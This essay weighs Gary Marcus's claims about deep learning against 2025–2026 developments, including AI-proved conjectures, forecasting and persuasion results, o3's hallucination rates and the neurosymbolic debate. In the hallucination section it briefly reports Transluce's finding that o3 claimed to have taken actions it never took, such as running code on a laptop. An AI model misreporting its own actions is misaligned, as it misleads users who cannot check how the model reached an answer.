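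Marcus compared the proof to IBM's Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, which he described as an amazing use of brute force that did not generalise to much else. The comparison is misleading about the machines, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and prose. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how a similar model had produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem a few months earlier. Working largely on its own, the model wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, several times as many as mathlib contains. Models can now build much of the formal library they need, so the years of human work behind mathlib are less of an obstacle to repeating the success elsewhere than Marcus suggests. The lack of anything like Lean in medicine is still an obstacle.

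Marcus also wrote that events had gone "exactly" as he predicted in 2024, because verifiable methods had helped more with mathematics than with other fields. But in 2024 he had gone further, suggesting that o3 might not work at all in fields where developers could not mass-produce practice problems. He also badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast rapid progress, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd. Most experts also underestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054.

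The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains about sceptics who respond to every advance by saying that nobody ever doubted it and naming something else that AI can't do. This complaint partly applies to Marcus. He named mathematics in advance as a field where the new models might do well, but his argument didn't indicate how far they would get.

### How much people guided the proofs

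The day after Marcus's essay on the Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. The determinant adds some products of entries and subtracts others, while the permanent adds all the same products. There are fast methods for the determinant, and Valiant conjectured that there are none for the permanent.

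For an n × n table, "fast" means that the number of additions and multiplications grows no faster than nᵏ for some fixed k, and nᵏ equals exp(k log n). Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic's proof gives a minimum of about exp(c (log n)^(4/3)) steps, where c is a constant. Since (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of log n, no fixed power of n is enough steps. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with an exponent of 5/4, but leads to the same conclusion. Both companies supplied Lean versions of their proofs.

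People seem to have contributed little to the mathematics of Anthropic's proof. According to the company's notes, as summarised by Faisal (2026) in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, a research version of Claude discovered the result, wrote the 70-page paper and produced the formal proof, and Anthropic's staff helped improve the presentation. Somebody still had to choose the problem and start the model, and Faisal's summary does not cover the prompts or any failed attempts. Aaronson compares the two companies' mathematics but does not discuss how OpenAI's staff directed their model.

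Other cases from 2026 point the same way:

- In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for more than fifty years. Howlett (2026), in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, writes that all it took was telling the model not to give up.
- In August, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to it. As Anthropic tells it, Claude tried 650 ideas at first, and over two sessions it found a new bound related to the hypothesis.
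- On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, which had been an open problem for decades. They credited the main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention", and then checked and simplified the argument themselves.

The last case is especially useful because the account comes from the researchers who used the model, not the company that sells it. The August result also bears on Marcus's remark about new concepts. According to Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math*, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said the problem had needed "a new real idea", which Claude's result seemed to provide.

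Marcus may still be right that Claude could not have proved the Riemann hypothesis without Alpöge. But expert guidance is no longer necessary for important new mathematics in general, so the need for it cannot explain why the success would stay confined to mathematics. These results do not affect his argument about verification, because they are all proofs, which a program or a patient expert can check.

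### Fields without a proof checker

Progress is somewhat uneven even among fields where programs can check the work. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 points on Epoch's combined index of mathematics tests but scored 164 on the software engineering index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. These gaps are small, and both models are strong in both fields. A better test of Marcus's prediction is whether models have also improved in fields without a tool like Lean.

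Forecasting is one such field. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest in predicting world events that is open to people and machines (Agence France-Presse, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). No AI had won it before. In a separate comparison, ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots finished in a statistical tie (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). Nobody can prove a forecast correct when it is made, but events settle it later. A developer can train a model on questions that have already been settled, as long as the model hasn't seen the outcomes. Forecasting therefore provides a good training signal, although a noisier one than mathematics, because a sensible forecast can turn out wrong.

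Persuasion is further from mathematics because it has no correct answers. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A developer could reward a model for changing people's minds or raising money, but each measurement requires a person, which makes training slow and expensive. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that these models are good only where a program can check their work. However, it does not answer Marcus's doubts about reliability, because a persuasive argument may be false.

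Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, studied the choice of which experiments to run, which is closer to open-ended judgement. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 human experts eight AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Compared with the best human attempt on each task, Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently. Eight tasks is a small sample, and AI research is unusually convenient because its experiments run on computers and often end in a score. A developer can reward a model for choosing experiments that lead to better scores, though the developer has to pay for the computing power to run them.

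All three fields still offer some training signal, so none of them is a clean test of what happens without one. They do show that Marcus confined the models' success too narrowly to mathematics and coding. Models can do well in a field that has no proof checker, and it may be enough that someone can eventually measure the outcome. His milder claim of 2026 fits the evidence better, because models have solved mathematical problems that no one had solved before, while in forecasting they roughly match the best professionals.

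Marcus quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn's remark that solving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract better. Much professional work is like negotiating a contract, in that the results may take years to appear and experts may disagree about whether they were good. Marcus's original prediction applies most clearly to such work but is also hardest to test there, because any reliable way of scoring the models could also be used to train them.

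## Hallucination, symbolic tools and whether the wall thesis stands

Marcus said in 2022 that pure scaling would not fix hallucination, among other failures. When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, the company's own tests suggested that the problem had got worse. OpenAI (2025) published the results in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, which describes the models' safety tests.

### OpenAI's figures of April 2025

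One test, PersonQA, asks for publicly available facts about people. The other, SimpleQA, has about 4,000 short factual questions on many subjects. For each model OpenAI gave an "accuracy" and a "hallucination rate", but it defined them loosely. It described both tests as measuring accuracy on attempted answers. If both figures were shares of attempted answers, however, they should add up to about 100%, and on PersonQA they add up to 63% for o1 and 92% for o3. They are probably shares of all questions, with the remainder unanswered. On that reading, the results were (in percent):

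| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 | 25 |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 | 36 |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 | 57 |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47 | 44 | 9 | 48 |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49 | 51 | 0 | 51 |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20 | 79 | 1 | 80 |

On PersonQA, o3 hallucinated about twice as often as o1. OpenAI said this was because o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes both more correct claims and more false ones. It also said it needed more research to understand the cause.

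Answering more often explains at least part of the rise. If o3 had answered 92% of the questions and got 25% of those wrong, as o1 did with the questions it answered, it would have been wrong on 23% of all the questions, not 33%. The remaining ten points may have the same cause, because the questions that o1 left unanswered were probably harder. For every 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. The totals would be the same if o3 had learned no more facts than o1 and had guessed at 29 questions that o1 left unanswered. Question-by-question results would show whether o3 had also got worse at the questions o1 did answer, but OpenAI did not publish them. On SimpleQA, where o1 already answered 91% of the questions and o3 could add fewer guesses, the hallucination rate rose by only seven points.

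OpenAI said it had expected o4-mini to do badly, since smaller models know less about the world. Size can't be the whole explanation, because o3-mini is also a small model, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Puzzled as New Models Show Rising Hallucination Rates* (2025) gives its PersonQA hallucination rate as 14.8%.

Slashdot also reported that Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, found o3 describing actions it had not taken, such as running code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT". PersonQA does not measure this kind of false statement. It may matter more to users than a wrong birthplace, which they can look up elsewhere, because they usually cannot check how a model reached its answer.

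In his newsletter, Marcus made less of the hallucination figures than the press did. On 23 April, a week after the system card appeared, he attacked o3 over the ARC retest. He pointed readers to Transluce's findings and to an argument by the researcher Toby Ord that o3 sometimes looked up answers online instead of working them out, but he did not mention PersonQA. In May he wrote one sentence saying that o3 hallucinated more than some of its predecessors, and in July he remarked in passing that it was worse than o1. The claim that hallucinations worsen "as reasoning models scale up" came from Slashdot. OpenAI had not said this, and the larger of the two models it released that April hallucinated less.

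### Two explanations of hallucination

Marcus's sentence from May comes from *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, which explains the problem through a short biography of the actor Harry Shearer. Google's AI Overviews had described Shearer, an American, as British and invented a name for his character in *This Is Spinal Tap*. Marcus argues that a language model stores which words tend to occur together but keeps no separate record for each person. Many actors and comedians are British, so "British" is a likely word near the name of an actor and comedian. In a 2001 book, he had warned that neural networks would overgeneralise in this way unless they had something like a database, which keeps facts about an individual separate from facts about a kind.

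In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper OpenAI published in September 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination to how models are trained and tested. They agree with Marcus that learning to predict text produces false statements, because some facts follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about a fifth of them wrong. A model could instead say that it doesn't know, but they argue that the usual tests discourage this. When a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses none, a model scores higher on average by guessing than by leaving a blank.

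"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a chosen confidence level. A correct answer earns one point, and "I don't know" earns none. A model that is right with probability p then expects p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. If t is 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, and a model can expect to gain by answering only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right.

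The PersonQA results fit this account better than Marcus's. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, o1 and o3 are the same kind of network, and neither has the database Marcus asks for, yet o3 hallucinated twice as often as o1. Marcus's account doesn't explain the difference, while a greater willingness to guess would explain much of it.

Marcus has better evidence in a study he cites from the same period. Researchers gave several models CNN articles and asked 60 questions about them, and between 15% and 60% of the answers contained hallucinations. Because the models had the articles, they did not need to guess, so these errors look more like the failure Marcus describes, in which a model does not check a statement against a record.

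### Hallucination in 2026

The April 2025 rise does not seem to have lasted, although nobody has published a series of results on the same test. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports a November result from AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2%, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. That figure is not comparable with o3's 33%, because the questions are different and the two organisations may calculate the rate differently.

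In September, OpenAI claimed leading factuality results for GPT-6 Astra. But the hallucination section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers only one test, based on cases that users had flagged, so it offers no direct comparison with o3.

Test designers have moved toward what Kalai and colleagues recommended. Artificial Analysis (2026) combines many tests into one index of model ability, and gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and another 5% to not hallucinating, so a model that guesses at everything now loses some credit for it.

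Models' false statements still cause harm outside tests. Voss cites a public tracker that had found 1,598 American court cases involving citations made up by AI by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one, a court ordered lawyers to pay more than $110,000 after they cited 15 cases that did not exist. The increase is weak evidence of how often models hallucinate, since many more lawyers may be using them and more people are looking for the errors. But it shows that the problem remained serious in a profession where citations are easy to check.

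### Diminishing returns from pure scaling

Whether the 2022 thesis stands depends on which version of it one means. Marcus has argued that pure scaling brings diminishing returns, that language models remain unreliable, and that further progress needs symbolic parts. All three claims appear in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, his February 2025 review of the 2022 essay.

Marcus argued in the review that companies had been scaling up data and computing power since OpenAI showed GPT-4 to Bill Gates in August 2022, and still had no model worthy of the name GPT-5. He noted that Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had reached similar views. Mind Matters quotes a later post in which he called Meta's disappointing Llama 4 one of the clearest signs of a wall, "in the sense of reaching a point of diminishing results". In September 2025 he concluded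 in *How to Rethink A.I.*, an essay for The New York Times, that he seemed to have been right.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had already given the main reply in his newsletter in December 2024. He argued that o3 showed developers had found something else to scale, since reinforcement learning and longer reasoning also turn more computing power into better results. Marcus acknowledged in his review that this second kind of scaling was working "to some degree". He thought it supported his argument, because he had written in his essay that the field would need new techniques.

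Marcus's definition of scaling has varied. His November 2024 definition excluded from scaling only fundamental changes of architecture. By that definition, o3 may well count as a product of scaling, because reinforcement learning changes a network's training but not necessarily its architecture. By July 2025 he was writing of scaling "as it was then defined", meaning only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. This narrower definition is fair to the 2022 debate, which was about scaling laws for that stage.

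Marcus was largely right under the narrow definition of a wall, and people in the industry now say much the same. But the new technique came from within deep learning, and its success counts against a literal reading of the essay's title and against the essay's further claim that deep learning would be only a small part of trustworthy AI.

### Lasting unreliability

In the same review, Marcus wrote that even the newest systems failed where he had predicted. His main example was Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes long reports. It had apparently made up numbers in a paper on tariffs, and Colin Fraser had found in tests that it confused which athletes had played for which teams and when. Marcus also admitted that his essay "didn't anticipate how well a system like Deep Research might work". This is a substantial concession, since the tool was built on o3, the model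 he had criticised two months earlier.

Marcus has kept to the claim about reliability. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (November 2026), he cited studies in which companies saw little return on their AI spending. He acknowledged that "there is an argument that things are improving", but doubted they would improve fast enough to justify the investment. Nine days later, in his post on the Riemann hypothesis, he wrote that current AI was still not trustworthy enough for many applications.

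Benjamin Todd objected in February 2025 that lists of things AI can't do keep going out of date. Marcus's own examples support this. In April 2025 he cited the models' poor results on Olympiad proofs, and the following year models were proving conjectures that had been open for decades. Hallucination is the exception, because it was on his list in 2022 and still belongs there.

That makes unreliability the best supported of his claims, but also the vaguest. Any error rate above zero leaves the problem unsolved, and Marcus does not say in these posts what rate would satisfy him. One false answer in 25 is tolerable in a first draft that someone will check, but not in a court filing. The claim also does not include a cause for the errors, so evidence for it does not yet show that deep learning is the wrong method.

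### The case for symbolic parts

In July 2025, after seven months of criticising o3, Marcus argued in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) that the model was a success for his own side.

Marcus reasoned that neural networks learn well but generalise poorly, while symbolic systems such as computer programs generalise well but don't learn. When o3 writes and runs Python code, a symbolic system does part of the work, so the combination is neurosymbolic. He quoted Chollet, who had said this was obvious. If such combinations do better than the network alone, the network lacked something that symbols supply.

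His main evidence was a graph from the launch of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI. It showed results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many disciplines. Without tools, the gains from extra computing power appeared to level off well below a perfect score, and with tools scores were much higher. Marcus conceded that the units on the horizontal axis were unclear, which makes it hard to judge how fast the gains were shrinking. In his own example, ChatGPT without code filled a crossword grid with non-words like "RCRCT", while o3 with code built a correct one.

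These comparisons show that tools help, which few people would now dispute, but not that tools were behind the rise of reasoning models. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, called tool use within the chain of thought the most interesting new ability of those two models. The earlier jump from GPT-4o to o1 on the AIME mathematics exam had come without such tool use.

Marcus replies that reasoning models also use symbolic techniques, such as searching through several solutions and combining the results. But o1 made most of its gain on the AIME with a single attempt at each problem, so there was nothing to combine. He also counts the "rule-based reward system" of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model similar to o1, as neurosymbolic. Those rules grade the model's answers during training, and the finished model does not contain them.

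A more basic objection is that a model which calls Python is still a neural network. The network chooses to use a program, writes it and interprets the output. This matters for Marcus's 1998 argument about the network trained on even numbers. A network that writes a one-line program returning x has stated a general rule with a variable, which the earlier network never did. The interpreter then executes the rule without error. On this view, the tool compensates for the network's unreliable execution, as a calculator does for a person, and the abstraction comes from the network. Marcus replies that the network's code still depends on similarity to its training examples and is often buggy when a problem is unfamiliar.

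In April 2026 Marcus extended the argument to Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, after its source code leaked. He concluded that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic." In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he described a central file of 3,167 lines, much of it hand-written if-then rules with 486 branch points, and in a post on X he counted 53 symbolic tools.

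The leaked code alone cannot support that conclusion. Testing the conclusion would require running the same model without the surrounding software, or an older model with it. The ARC-AGI-3 games come close to such a test, and the results support both sides. Specially written software greatly raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score without any retraining, but GPT-6 Astra far outscored Sol even in the standard setup, which has no such software. Software can make up for ability that a model lacks, and a better model may need less of this help.

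Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is known for the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods that exploit more computing power tend to overtake methods based on human knowledge. Scientific American quotes him as saying that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". His objection applies better to Claude Code's hand-written rules than to a Python interpreter, a general-purpose tool that becomes more useful as the model improves.

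### The charge of moving the goalposts

Many readers of Marcus's July 2025 post, *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, thought he had changed his position to fit events. In an online discussion of the post, one anonymous commenter called the argument a surrender and wrote that if giving a language model Python counts as a win for Marcus, the big AI companies have been "winning" since 2022.

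Marcus replies that he never wanted to abandon deep learning. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), which he quotes in the July post, he described it as "one tool among many", a power screwdriver in a world that also needs hammers and wrenches. He recommended hybrid systems in the second half of the 2022 essay and again in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, published in July 2024, before o1 and o3. In May 2026 he wrote on X that he sees the laboratories' use of symbolic tools as vindication, not a failure on their part, and that people would soon forget they had ever argued otherwise.

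Some deep learning researchers had certainly dismissed hybrid systems. In 2018 Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of deep learning, compared such systems to adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car, and said that recent progress had not come "from people putting programs inside". Marcus supported the use of symbols before o3 appeared, so the charge that he adopted this position afterwards is unfair.

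It has more force against his forecasts. The July 2024 post also predicted that generative AI "will soon flame out", which it did not. In the February 2025 review, Marcus said there had been one more huge advance since 2022, GPT-4. He admitted that the essay had not predicted exactly one leap, but called the outcome "broadly consistent" with its warnings. Almost any outcome between a complete halt and general intelligence would have been consistent with them. In an earlier review, two years after the essay, Marcus had said he would change little apart from the examples and "slightly softening the title".

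The term "neurosymbolic" has also become very broad. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus call the field a "broad church". In 2001 Marcus asked for something more specific: operations on variables, structured representations that distinguish "horse rides astronaut" from "astronaut rides horse", and database-like records of individuals. A Python interpreter supplies operations on variables but does not give the network a reliable record of individuals, and o3, which could run Python, still hallucinated more than o1.

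Marcus accepts much of this. He wrote in July 2025 that attaching a code interpreter to a language model has value but may not lead to AGI, and that symbols are probably necessary but not sufficient. This position is reasonable, but it makes his thesis hard to test. If a model succeeds with Python, Marcus can credit the symbols, and if it fails, he can say the model and the interpreter need closer integration.
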